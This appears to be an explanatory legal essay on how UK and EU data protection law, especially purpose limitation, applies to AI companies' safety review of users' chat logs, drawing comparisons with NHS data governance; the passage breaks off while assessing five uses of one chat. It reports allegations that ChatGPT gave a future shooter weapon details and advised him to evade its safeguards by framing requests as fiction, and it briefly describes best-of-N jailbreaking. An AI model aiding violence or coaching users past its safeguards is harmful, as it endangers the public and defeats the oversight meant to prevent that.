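# Purpose limitation and the review of AI users' conversation logs for safety: lessons from NHS data governance

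## What is a conversation log, and why is reading one for safety a legal question?

A conversation log is the stored record of a user's exchanges with an AI model. It includes the user's messages, the model's answers, any files the user uploaded, any actions the model took through other software, and data about the account and device. Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT keep these logs and review some of them for safety. Safety review means any examination of logs, by software or by people, to detect harm, investigate an incident or study how a model behaves.

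The legal question arises because the user typed those words to get an answer, and the company now wants to use them for another purpose, though one few people object to. Data protection law in the UK and the EU regulates this reuse. The main texts are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK GDPR, the version the UK kept when it left the EU and has since amended, most recently through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, states in *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025) that all of the Act's data protection provisions are now in force. Both GDPRs apply to the "processing" of personal data, which covers almost anything an organisation can do with it, including collecting, storing, searching, reading and deleting. A program that scans chats is therefore processing them even if no employee reads them.

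The National Health Service (NHS) faced the same problem long before chatbots existed. Patients tell doctors intimate things to get treated, and then researchers, planners and auditors want the same records for other work. The NHS has procedures for deciding who may have them, including a statutory permission to use confidential records without asking each patient, and it has made some public mistakes in those decisions. AI developers hold records that are often as intimate, but they have had only a few years to settle who may read them and for what, and have so far largely decided this for themselves. Chat logs differ from medical records in ways that limit the comparison, but the NHS has at least had to answer the question case by case.

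### A conversation in Leeds

Suppose a woman in Leeds opens a consumer chatbot. She lists the medicines she takes and asks whether she can combine two of them. She mentions her brother by name. She also writes that she no longer wants to live. The model gives her a wrong answer about the two drugs.

A pharmacy database would store each prescription as a row, with columns such as patient number, drug code, dose and date. Whoever built the table decided in advance what it could contain, so an administrator can hide the name column from an analyst and leave the rest visible. A chat log has no columns, so a user might mention her medicines, her brother's name and her despair in one sentence, without anyone at the company knowing in advance that she would. Someone or something has to read the log to find out whether it contains sensitive information, which is a problem if the aim was to avoid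 reading such information.

### What the log holds

If her chatbot were ChatGPT, the log would hold more than the words on her screen. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* lists prompts, files, images, audio, video and data from connected services among the content the company collects. Her browser or phone would also send her IP address, the time of each request and device details, and OpenAI would work out her rough location from the IP address. If she linked her phone's address book, the company would also upload information about her contacts, including people who have never used the product.

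Users can see much of this for themselves, because the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their data. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, used that right to build a research collection, paying 300 regular users in the United States, Germany, Italy, France and Spain to request and share their ChatGPT histories. An export contained the user's profile (which the researchers did not collect), every conversation with its time stamps and the model that answered, the user's ratings of replies, and files. The average participant had about 460 conversations over nearly two years. Participants disclosed personal data in 35% of conversations, and information about family and friends was the second most common type, just behind locations and just ahead of health. The 35% is a rough figure, because the study took only people with at least 100 conversations and a language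 model did the labelling, with 79% accuracy on personal data in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

Users often disclose health information, though much of it is mild. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used a language model to analyse 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal health information in 21% of them. In the largest group of these, people gave their age, gender or job to frame a health question. The next largest group concerned diet, sleep and exercise. Symptoms made up 16% of the conversations containing health information, and stigmatised matters such as mental health, HIV or drug use made up 8%, or a little under 2% of all conversations. Nobody in the sample lived in Britain, where seeing a GP is free, so the rate there may well differ. If it were similar, a service handling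 ten million conversations a day would receive about 170,000 disclosures of stigmatised matters daily.

Many of the people mentioned in a log never used the chatbot. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an early study of chats that users had chosen to share, found that users commonly disclosed other people's data when a task involved friends, colleagues or clients. One user shared emails about a complaint over living conditions and asked what to do next. The brother in Leeds is in the same position as that user's correspondent. He may have no account, he saw no privacy notice, and he probably doesn't know that a chatbot company holds his name alongside details of his sister's medicines.

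A chat log can still reveal personal details after users' explicit statements about themselves are removed. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied histories from the same four countries. They left out every message in which a language model spotted an explicit statement about age, gender, religion, ethnicity or family role, then had the model guess each user's country and gender from the rest. It scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, on a measure where 1 is perfect. But Brazilians are easy to identify if they write in Portuguese, the model mistook about half of the women for men, and knowing a user's country and gender is far from knowing her name. Still, clues about a person are spread throughout a chat, so they can't be removed by deleting a single field.

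Logs include notes that the model writes about the user. ChatGPT's memory feature saves short facts for use in later chats, so a passing remark can become a lasting entry. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such notes from donated histories. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. About 7% contained data in the legally most sensitive class, most often health, although OpenAI's documentation described the system as trained not to save sensitive facts unless asked.

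When someone uses an agent, the log can record actions as well as words. An agent is a model that uses other software to do things such as open web pages, edit files and send messages. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a session log that holds the prompts, the model's reasoning, its replies, and each call to a tool, including what the agent sent and what came back. ChatGPT's agent also takes screenshots of its browser window as it works. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, these stay in the conversation history until the user deletes the chat, and deletion from the company's systems can then take up to 90 days. If the woman in Leeds had asked an agent to reorder her prescription, the log might hold a picture of her pharmacy account.

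More detail doesn't always make such a log more useful to the people it affects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that a message was sent but not which request authorised the recipient. Keeping everything isn't a good solution, because it can expose credentials and private records to developers or auditors who don't need them.

### The legal terms

Personal data is any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The statutory definition, which ICO's *What is personal data* reproduces, mentions names, location data, online identifiers and factors specific to someone's mental, economic or social identity. The Leeds chat qualifies because it is linked to an account. The part about the brother is his personal data as well as hers, and he has rights in it too.

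The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles data on the controller's instructions. Under the ICO's *A guide to controllers and processors*, an organisation that determines the purposes is a controller regardless of its contract. OpenAI's privacy policy names its American company OpenAI OpCo, LLC as the controller for ordinary ChatGPT users in the UK, and an Irish affiliate for users in the EU. The policy excludes content that OpenAI handles for business customers. So if the woman had typed her words into a pharmacy chain's chatbot built on OpenAI's model, the chain would probably be the controller and OpenAI its processor, at least until OpenAI began reading chats for its own purposes. Agents make these roles harder to assign because several companies may be involved in one task, and in January 2026 the ICO listed the division of roles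 among the new data protection risks that agents bring.

Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation may not use personal data in a way incompatible with the purpose it collected the data for. Any use for a different purpose is "further processing". The ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation* gives the example of a GP who gives the patient list to a spouse who runs a travel agency, so that the agency can offer holiday deals to patients who need recuperation. The patients gave their details to get treatment, and the ICO treats the disclosure as incompatible. Less obvious cases go through a compatibility test, which considers factors such as what people would reasonably expect. A company cannot always avoid the problem by announcing a very broad set of purposes at the start, because in the ICO's view, telling people about fundamentally unfair processing does not make it fair.

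A lawful basis is one of the grounds in Article 6 of either GDPR, and every use of personal data needs at least one. ICO's *A guide to lawful basis* lists seven for the UK:

- consent;
- a contract with the person;
- a legal obligation;
- vital interests, meaning the protection of someone's life;
- a public task;
- a recognised legitimate interest, a ground that the UK introduced in February 2026 for listed purposes such as preventing crime or safeguarding vulnerable people;
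- legitimate interests, which allows necessary processing for a real interest unless the affected person's interests or rights outweigh it.

The EU has the same list without the recognised legitimate interest. All of these grounds except consent require the processing to be "necessary". The ICO interprets this to mean that the processing must be more than useful, and that the ground fails if the organisation could reasonably achieve the same purpose by less intrusive means or with less data. This matters for logs because a company can often choose between reading a whole chat, reading an extract and seeing only a count.

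Special category data gets extra protection. ICO's *Special category data* lists its types as racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used for identification, health, sex life and sexual orientation. To use any of it, an organisation needs a lawful basis and must also meet one of ten conditions in Article 9. These types don't always match what people find private. Bank details aren't included, for example. A broken leg counts as well as depression, as ICO's *What is special category data?* points out, because both are data about health. The woman's list of medicines reveals her state of health, and the sentence about not wanting to live very likely does too.

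So any later use of her chat must be for the original purpose or a compatible one, and it must have a lawful basis. If the data is special category data, the use must also meet an Article 9 condition. These are separate tests, and passing one does not satisfy the others. ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse* quotes a provision of the UK GDPR under which compatibility alone does not make processing lawful. A use can also have a lawful basis and still fail the purpose test. The GP with the travel-agent spouse might have an honest commercial interest in those holidays, but the disclosure would still be incompatible with the original purpose.

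### Five later uses of one chat

The company now has the Leeds chat on its servers. Over the following months it puts the chat to five more uses.

1. Software scans the chat for signs of harm.
2. An employee reads it to decide whether the company should act.
3. Investigators reconstruct why the model gave wrong advice about the two drugs.
4. Researchers count similar errors across all the company's logs.
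5. Engineers use the chat to train a detector or a model.

The tests apply to each use separately, so a company can't justify them all together by calling them safety work. The people involved also need different things from the chat. The employee may need to know who the woman is, or at least how to reach her, and may have very little time. The investigators are looking into the model's mistake, so they need the drug names and exact wording but not the brother's name. The researchers who count errors could probably do without her identity, but they need everyone else's chats too, most of which contain nothing wrong. The scan also covers everyone, and nobody can tell beforehand whose chat will matter. Training is the hardest use to undo, since deleting the chat afterwards doesn't change the trained model.

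They also differ in whom they help. The scan and the employee's reading could help the woman that same evening. The investigation might help her too, if it leads someone to send her a correction. Counting errors and training a detector would mostly help other people later. The NHS makes a roughly similar distinction between direct care, which is the care of an identified patient by those treating her, and secondary use, which is any other use of her record.

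## How do AI developers review conversations now, and what legal basis do they give?

If the woman in Leeds had typed her message into ChatGPT, software would probably have examined it before any employee did. OpenAI's August 2026 policy for Europe lists preventing fraud, crime and misuse among its purposes, including by "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". That wording covers ordinary chats as well as suspicious ones.

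Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, does much the same. Under its *Usage Policy*, a Safeguards Team runs the detection and monitoring, and some safeguards can block an answer in real time. The company looks for child sexual abuse images by comparing a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with those of known images. It also uses classifiers, models trained to sort content into harmful and harmless.

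The woman broke no rule by writing that she no longer wanted to live. Anthropic's rules forbid asking for methods of suicide, but she asked only about her medicines. Software might still flag her chat. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, has compared the January and July 2026 versions of Anthropic's privacy policy. The January version described flags for content that might violate the Usage Policy, and the July version adds "harmful content" as a separate reason. The new wording may only describe what the detectors already did, but it means that a conversation can be flagged even when the user isn't suspected of doing anything wrong.

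### Who reads a flagged conversation

Anthropic states that its employees cannot open a consumer's chats by default, with two exceptions. Users can agree to share a chat when they give feedback, and designated members of the Trust & Safety team can read one when they need it to enforce the Usage Policy.

Users can easily trigger the feedback exception by accident. Under the July policy, Anthropic may store an entire conversation when a user clicks the thumbs-down button. If the woman had used Claude and given a thumbs-down to the wrong answer about her two drugs, the company could also have kept her brother's name and her remark about not wanting to live.

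The enforcement exception fits her case badly, because it allows staff to read chats to enforce rules, and she needed someone to notice that she was in danger. The July privacy policy adds protecting the user's safety to its list of purposes, so Anthropic presumably thinks it may read such a chat, but the company's page on employee access doesn't mention that reason.

OpenAI's privacy policy has no comparable rule on when an employee may open a chat, though it links to a separate page about monitoring. The policy allows outside companies that provide "support and safety services" to handle personal data on OpenAI's instructions, so the person who reads a flagged conversation may not work for OpenAI.

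### Bans, appeals and what review finds

After a review, Anthropic may warn a user, slow down or limit the account, suspend it or close it. It may also ask the user to verify their identity. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reported in 2026 that a "small subset" of users with flagged accounts would have to upload an identity document and a selfie. A flag from a detector can therefore lead the company to collect more personal data about the user.

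Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025, nearly 8,000 a day. Users filed 52,000 appeals, and the company reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed. The 3% is not an error rate, because most banned users never appealed and some bans had nothing to do with the content of a chat. For example, using Claude from an unsupported country is also grounds for a ban.

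Anthropic's privacy policy also states that the company does not use software alone to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The company bans 8,000 accounts a day, so either people check a great many of those bans or the company doesn't regard losing a chatbot account as significant. The second seems more likely, but that view would be hard to defend when a user relies on the account for work.

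In the same six months, the company reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. These reports are probably the least disputed result of safety review.

Logs can also expose organised deception that its targets are unlikely to spot. For example, Anthropic forbids people to use Claude to run fake personas or media outlets that mislead the public. If someone broke that rule by having Claude write articles under an invented journalist's name, an editor who received one would see a plausible freelancer, but Anthropic could look at the account used to help write it.

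### How long the companies keep conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to erase a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, with exceptions for safety. The periods below come from OpenAI's privacy policy and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer accounts.

| Type of conversation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The user deletes it | Erased within 30 days | Erased within 30 days |
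| The user allows training on it | No fixed period; a de-identified copy can outlast deletion | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
| It breaks the rules | No fixed period if OpenAI bans the content or the account | Up to 2 years if software flags it as a violation |
| The detector's scores for it | Not listed separately | Up to 7 years for a flagged chat |

OpenAI's safety exception also covers Temporary Chats, which otherwise disappear within 30 days.

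Anthropic gives more precise figures, but oddly, it can keep the detector's score for five years longer than the chat it describes. If the score stays linked to an account, then from the third year onwards Anthropic could hold a record that someone's conversation looked dangerous, without the conversation to check it against.

### Opting out of training

Users of both services can opt out of having their chats used to train models, but for Claude users the opt-out doesn't cover flagged conversations. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the company will still use these chats for "model improvement", in order to detect harmful content better, enforce its policies or "advance AI safety research". Anthropic's help page, *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, repeats the exception in similar words.

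The January version had the same sentence, so this wasn't new in the July revision, but it is broader than what Anthropic allowed before. A policy from February 2025 limited the use of flagged chats to improving Anthropic's ability to detect violations of its Usage Policy and enforce it. That is a fairly narrow purpose, whereas safety research could include almost any study of how a model behaves. The research uses chats from people who asked not to take part in training, selected by software that is sometimes wrong.

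Before training its safety models on flagged content, Anthropic separates the content from the user's ID. It reserves the right to reconnect the two if it needs to enforce its terms against the person responsible. Legally, the chats are therefore pseudonymised data, which someone with additional information can still link to a person, and they remain personal data in Anthropic's hands.

### When the company tells someone else

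OpenAI's policy permits disclosure to government authorities, "industry peers" and other third parties on several grounds, such as protecting the safety of users or the public, or OpenAI determining in its "sole discretion" that someone violated its terms or the law. Anthropic's July policy requires a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary, for instance to prevent serious harm to a person or property. Anthropic commits to reporting child sexual abuse material to the authorities. For most other dangers, both companies write that they "may" disclose, which leaves the decision to their staff.

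The best-known example of such a decision involves Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It was one of the worst school shootings in Canada's history. OpenAI had banned an account of Van Rootselaar's in June 2025. Automated tools and human investigators had identified the account while looking for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", according to a company statement quoted in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

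The detector flagged the user's conversations, and people read them. Israel National News, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days and that employees debated whether these indicated a real threat. Some wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. According to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and concluded that the activity didn't meet its threshold.

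That threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page by the law firm Edelson and so not a neutral source. The page also reports OpenAI's concern that frequent referrals could distress young people when officers turn up unannounced. The concern is reasonable even after a massacre, because a company that reported every violent fantasy would send police to the homes of many people who were writing fiction or venting. Without knowing how many other accounts looked as alarming in June 2025 but led to no violence, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the threshold was too high or staff misjudged one case.

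OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting, as police confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. Company representatives then met Canadian ministers, who called the meeting "disappointing". *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI then overhauled its safety protocols and disclosed that the shooter had a second account, so banning the first had not kept the shooter off the service. OpenAI also said it "would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement" if it discovered the account today, which means it now judges the same evidence differently.

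In September the American magazine Mother Jones published an account of the chats. It alleges that ChatGPT vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting requests as fiction, according to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The magazine doesn't describe its sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) gives the Canadian government's response and says the journalist was still waiting for answers from OpenAI. If the allegations are true, the log contained evidence of a serious fault in the model as well as a possible threat from the user, and banning the user doesn't fix the fault. It is unclear whether the employees who read the chats in June 2025 noticed the fault.

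The threshold Edelson quotes would not have helped the woman in Leeds, because it concerns harm to others. OpenAI alerts parents when it detects a serious risk to a teenager whose account is linked to theirs, but she is an adult. Its privacy policy would allow the company to contact the emergency services about her but would not require it to.

### Can a company scan chats without storing them?

The European Commission runs a generative AI service called GPT@EC for staff of the EU institutions. Its users include employees of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how those institutions handle personal data. An EDPS data protection notice describes how their chats are handled. A program called the AI Safety Scanner, running on the Commission's own servers, checks every prompt and reply for abusive or harmful content as it passes through, and stores nothing for that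 purpose. The cloud provider's own abuse monitoring is off, and contracts restrict the cloud companies from viewing prompts or replies.

The Commission does keep the chats for auditing. Its audit log records each user's ID, email and IP address, the full text of the exchange and the scanner's result, and the Commission holds it for a year. The notice describes these chat details as encrypted and unreadable to anyone, including system administrators. That description can't be complete, since a log that nobody could decrypt would be useless for an audit, and the notice also allows log files to be used to investigate security incidents. Presumably someone can decrypt the chat details under a separate procedure.

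The Commission's position is easier than a chatbot company's because its users are public employees who log in under their own names to do their jobs, and it doesn't train models on what they write. A company serving anonymous users has to expect deliberate attacks, some of which can't be detected from a single message. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. A detector that doesn't retain messages after checking them may miss the pattern.

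For this reason Anthropic has, since 9 June 2026, kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose chats it previously didn't store. Only a small group of approved reviewers may read them, and a tamper-proof log records every access. On its page about consumer accounts, Anthropic also promises restricted access but doesn't mention such a log. The case for keeping chats is convincing for attacks spread over many requests, but much weaker for a message like the woman's, which a scanner could assess immediately.

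### The legal bases the companies list

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a table listing their purposes for using personal data and the lawful bases for each. To prevent fraud, crime and misuse, OpenAI relies on a legal obligation where it has one, and otherwise on its own and third parties' legitimate interests. For protecting people's safety and enforcing its terms, which includes monitoring content, it lists the same two bases plus vital interests, for which its example is alerts about teenagers. It relies on legitimate interests for research and model training.

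Under this scheme, most of the five later uses of the Leeds chat would rely on legitimate interests. If an employee read it that evening to decide whether the woman was in danger, the company might also rely on vital interests. None of these rows gives consent as the basis for safety review, so she couldn't stop it by withdrawing hers. OpenAI's policy does let her object to processing based on legitimate interests, but the company may refuse if it has compelling grounds. Listing a legal basis doesn't establish that it is sound.

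The legal basis for GPT@EC is different. The EDPS relies on its public-interest tasks, under the regulation that applies to EU institutions in place of the GDPR. Private chatbot companies generally have no such tasks to rely on.

In *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Anthropic told users that its July 2026 changes added "clarity" about its legal bases, but the changes also altered the substance of the policy's table of legal bases. The row on preventing abuse already listed legitimate interests and legal obligation, and now also lists vital interests. The rows on research and on model training gained the entry "Scientific Research". These entries probably still stand, since the policy's next revision, dated 10 September 2026, mainly reworked the section for Korean residents, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*.

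Article 6 of the GDPR does not list scientific research as a lawful basis. Other GDPR provisions make allowances for research, and Anthropic probably means to rely on those as well, since it still lists legitimate interests in the same rows. The allowances would have to cover more than safety work, because the July policy extends the company's research purpose to "broader research on AI-related topics such as the societal impacts of AI".

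## Is safety review compatible with the purpose a conversation was collected for?

The answer often depends on whether the company named safety review as one of its purposes before the user typed their message. If it did, it collected the chat partly for safety review and doesn't have to show that reading it fits some other purpose. If it didn't, reading the chat is further processing, and the company must show that this is compatible with the purpose of answering the user's question.

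OpenAI and Anthropic mention monitoring in their privacy policies, so they would presumably argue that safety review was a purpose from the start. The ICO would probably accept that in many cases. In its view, an organisation that records its purposes and lists them in its privacy notice is likely to have specified them. But the purpose also has to be specific enough, and the company has to have stated it in time.

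### How specific a purpose must be

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* discusses compatibility in detail. The Working Party was a body of European data protection regulators, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has since replaced. The opinion interprets the law that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR kept the requirement that purposes be "specified, explicit and legitimate".

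The Working Party holds that a purpose must be detailed enough to show which uses it includes and which it doesn't. It says "IT-security purposes" and "future research" are usually too vague. A policy that gave its purpose only as "safety" would probably fail for the same reason. OpenAI's wording is much more specific, since it names fraud, crime and misuse and mentions monitoring content. Anthropic's "advance AI safety research" is so similar to "future research" that it may also be too vague.

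Companies may group related operations under one overall purpose, but they shouldn't use a broad purpose to justify uses only remotely connected to the original one. A longer notice doesn't justify those uses either. If a notice is misleading or contains surprising terms, the Working Party would work out the real purposes from the facts and from what users reasonably expected.

The company must also specify its purposes by the time it collects the data. Anthropic added the user's own safety to its list of purposes in July 2026, so protecting the user is arguably a new purpose for a chat from that spring. Anthropic would then have to show that this purpose is compatible with the original ones, which should be easy in this case.

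### The Digi case

The EU's Court of Justice has considered how far a company may reuse customer data to fix its own mistakes. After a technical problem in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied about a third of its customer data into a separate database for testing. According to the legal publisher Lexxion, an ethical hacker got into that database in September 2019 and told the company. Digi reported the breach to the Hungarian regulator, which fined it for violating purpose limitation and for keeping the data too long.

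In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the court held that a company may copy customer data into a new database to run tests and correct errors, if this is compatible with the purposes it collected the data for. Digi had collected the data to make and perform subscription contracts. The court saw a specific link between those contracts and the troubleshooting, because errors could interfere with the service customers paid for. But it held that Digi could not keep the copy longer than the testing and corrections required. The database had existed for about 17 months when a hacker found it.

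Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling permits. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* suggests that satisfying even one of the GDPR's compatibility factors may be enough. *The CJEU Delves into Purpose and Storage Limitation in Digi* (2022), a case note, emphasises that the court expects a "concrete link" between purposes and a "granular necessity" for the processing. The case note's stricter reading seems better, because if one favourable factor were enough, a company could justify almost any reuse by encrypting the data first.

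Digi helps a chatbot company that wants to find out why its model gave a wrong answer, but it helps much less if the company wants to build something new from the same chats. UK courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because the court decided it after the UK left the EU.

### The compatibility test

When a company wants to use data for a new purpose, Article 6(4) of the EU GDPR and Article 8A of the UK GDPR require it to consider nearly the same factors:

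- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context of collection, including the relationship between the person and the company;
- the nature of the data or the processing, and especially whether it involves special category data;
- the possible consequences for the people concerned;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

Section 71 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved the UK's compatibility test into Article 8A of the UK GDPR. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the commencement table in Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Neither the old nor the new version of the test gives an exhaustive list of factors, and the ICO expects a company that holds children's data to take that into account as well.

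The Working Party expected a company to weigh the factors together rather than by formula, so good safeguards could make up for a weaker link between the purposes. One safeguard is "functional separation", which means arranging the data so that nobody can use it to make decisions about the individuals in it. A company has less room to reuse data that is more sensitive, or to reuse data in ways that would surprise people.

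The context of collection is hard to assess for chatbots because users' expectations may differ. The Working Party lists diaries, email services and life-logging apps among the services that may lead people to expect stricter confidentiality. A woman who tells a chatbot that she no longer wants to live is using it rather like a diary. But a chatbot replies, and some users would therefore expect the service to notice when they are in danger.

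Her brother has no relationship with the company, so he can hardly have expected it to use his name for anything. The UK text now expressly covers data that a company collected "from the data subject or otherwise", which includes what she wrote about him. This is a good reason to remove his name from any copy where it isn't needed.

### Uses that UK law accepts as compatible

A UK company can sometimes skip the test, because Article 8A lists several uses that automatically count as compatible. These include any specific and legitimate use that the person newly consents to, and processing done to comply with the data protection principles. A company could rely on the second to remove names from old logs, even if it had never told users it would.

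Annex 2 of the UK GDPR adds a list of public-interest purposes. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 2 Purpose limitation* reproduces the full text. These are the purposes most relevant to conversation logs:

- detecting, investigating or preventing crime;
- protecting public security;
- protecting someone's vital interests;
- safeguarding a child or an adult at risk;
- complying with a legal obligation, such as a court order.

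The government's explanatory notes to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirm that no other law has to authorise the use. The use must still be necessary. The ICO interprets "necessary" in *What are the annex 2 compatibility conditions?* to mean that the use is a targeted and proportionate way of achieving the purpose, and that there is no reasonable and less intrusive alternative.

In an example from the ICO's *Crime compatibility condition*, a member of the public accuses a company's employee of assault, and the employee denies having been on site. The company keeps sign-in records for health and safety, but it may check that employee's record for the date and share it with the police. The condition isn't limited to a single suspect, but a company's search of every user's old chats for crimes would be much harder to call targeted.

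The safeguarding condition is also narrow. The company must have reasonable cause to suspect that an adult has needs for care and support, is at risk of harm, and cannot protect themselves because of those needs. One despairing sentence in a chat about medicines may not be enough to suspect all three. The vital interests condition fits the case of the woman in Leeds better.

Open Rights Group (2026), a British digital rights organisation, calls the new rules an "expansive exemption" from purpose limitation. It has a point, because a company that meets an Annex 2 condition no longer has to consider what its users expected, and ministers can add further conditions with Parliament's approval. But the requirement that the processing be necessary limits companies if the ICO enforces it, and many users would want an exception for most of the listed purposes.

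The EU has no equivalent of Annex 2. A company there must pass the compatibility test unless it has the person's consent, can rely on the rules for research, statistics or archiving, or can point to an EU or national law that justifies the new use. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* describes how the Court of Justice applied the last exception to a staff register that a Swedish company had kept for tax inspections. The company's opponent in a civil case wanted to see the register, and the court required the national judge to consider whether disclosure was necessary and proportionate.

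#### Data collected by consent

UK companies have less freedom to reuse data they collected on the basis of consent. They can reuse it if they obtain fresh consent or need to reuse it to comply with the data protection principles. They can also rely on Annex 2, or on another law protecting an important public interest, but only if they can't reasonably be expected to ask for consent. They can't use the general compatibility test, and the ICO's table of permitted reuses has a "No" for research.

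Suppose a company invited users to donate chats for a translation project and relied on their consent. It couldn't later use those chats to study suicide risk without asking again. If it had collected the same chats to perform a contract, it might have been able to. Relying on consent leaves the company with less freedom because the donors agreed only to the translation project. The EU's purpose limitation rule doesn't contain this restriction on reusing data collected by consent for research.

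#### Why a compatible use may still be unlawful

A compatible use still needs a lawful basis. According to the explanatory notes to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company cannot keep relying on its original basis if that basis doesn't suit the new purpose. For example, a contract to answer questions may justify processing the woman's message to reply to her, but it doesn't necessarily justify using the message in a study.

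It used to be less clear whether a compatible use needs a separate legal basis. An introductory passage of the EU GDPR suggests that it doesn't, but the ICO changed its guidance on the point in October 2022, and the EDPB now also expects a valid basis for reuse in research.

### When safety work counts as research

In the UK and the EU, a company that reuses data for scientific research doesn't need to run the compatibility test if it applies the required safeguards, though the UK makes an exception for data collected by consent. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to call their safety work research.

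Section 67 of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research broadly. It covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", even when a company pays for it and hopes to profit from the results. This includes technological development that can itself reasonably be described as scientific. Public health studies count only if they are also in the public interest.

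Regulators have tried to make these definitions more precise. ICO's *What is research related processing?* (2026) is a draft on which the ICO consulted until May 2026. The EDPB adopted its own guidelines on 16 April 2026 and opened them to public consultation. EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026) summarises them. The two sets of criteria overlap a good deal:

| | ICO draft | EDPB guidelines |
|---|---|---|
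| Aim | An improvement that benefits the whole field | A contribution to society's knowledge and wellbeing |
| Method | Planned, documented and ethical | Methodical, and in line with ethical standards |
| Novelty | An outcome that isn't obvious even to experts | Potential to add to knowledge or apply it in new ways |
| Openness | Sharing must be possible, but publication isn't required | Verifiable and transparent |
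| Independence | Researchers' freedom counts as evidence | Autonomy and independence are a factor |

Neither regulator excludes companies. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board releases new guidelines*, profit-making research can qualify in the EU, but internal analysis solely for marketing or product promotion does not. The EU criteria look harder for a developer's own safety team to satisfy, because its managers may choose the questions and keep the answers confidential.

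The ICO gives a fairly generous example of a commercial project that qualifies as scientific research. A company that checks people's faces against their identity documents discovers that its software is less accurate for some groups. It studies the weakness, with safeguards, and uses the results only to train the algorithm to make better decisions. The ICO would count this as research even though the company is improving a product it sells.

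By analogy, a study of why models give dangerous advice about combining medicines would probably qualify as research if the answer were unknown, the method sound and the results useful to other developers. Adjusting an existing detector to raise fewer false alarms would probably not qualify, because the ICO's draft counts customising existing technology as evidence against research unless it is unclear whether the customisation is possible. Many projects will fall between these examples. A company can assess its own project by asking whether, before it opened the logs, it could have written down what it didn't know and how the data would help it find out.

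Calling a project research also brings restrictions. Under section 86 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, except when collecting or anonymising the data, a UK company may use personal data for research only if it couldn't do the research without it. The company must take steps to minimise the data, for example by pseudonymising it, and the work must not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. It cannot use the research route to make decisions about a particular person in the data, except in approved medical research.

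This last restriction is a problem for projects that combine research with enforcement. Anthropic, for instance, reserves the right to reconnect its safety training data with users' IDs to enforce its terms. If a project's purposes include enforcement, it cannot use the research route. If the company reconnects the data with IDs later for a separate reason, it must justify that step separately.

### The five uses of the Leeds chat

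The automated scan is probably compatible. In most cases the company has told users about monitoring before they type anything, so the company doesn't need the compatibility test. Even without that notice, scanning for signs of immediate danger is closely related to running a service that people use when they are in distress, and most users would experience no consequences. The best argument against the scan is that it covers everyone's intimate messages to find the few that suggest danger, and a false alarm can lead to a stranger reading someone's chat. The company should therefore scan only for a limited set of dangers. A detector that also recorded users' political opinions would need a different justification.

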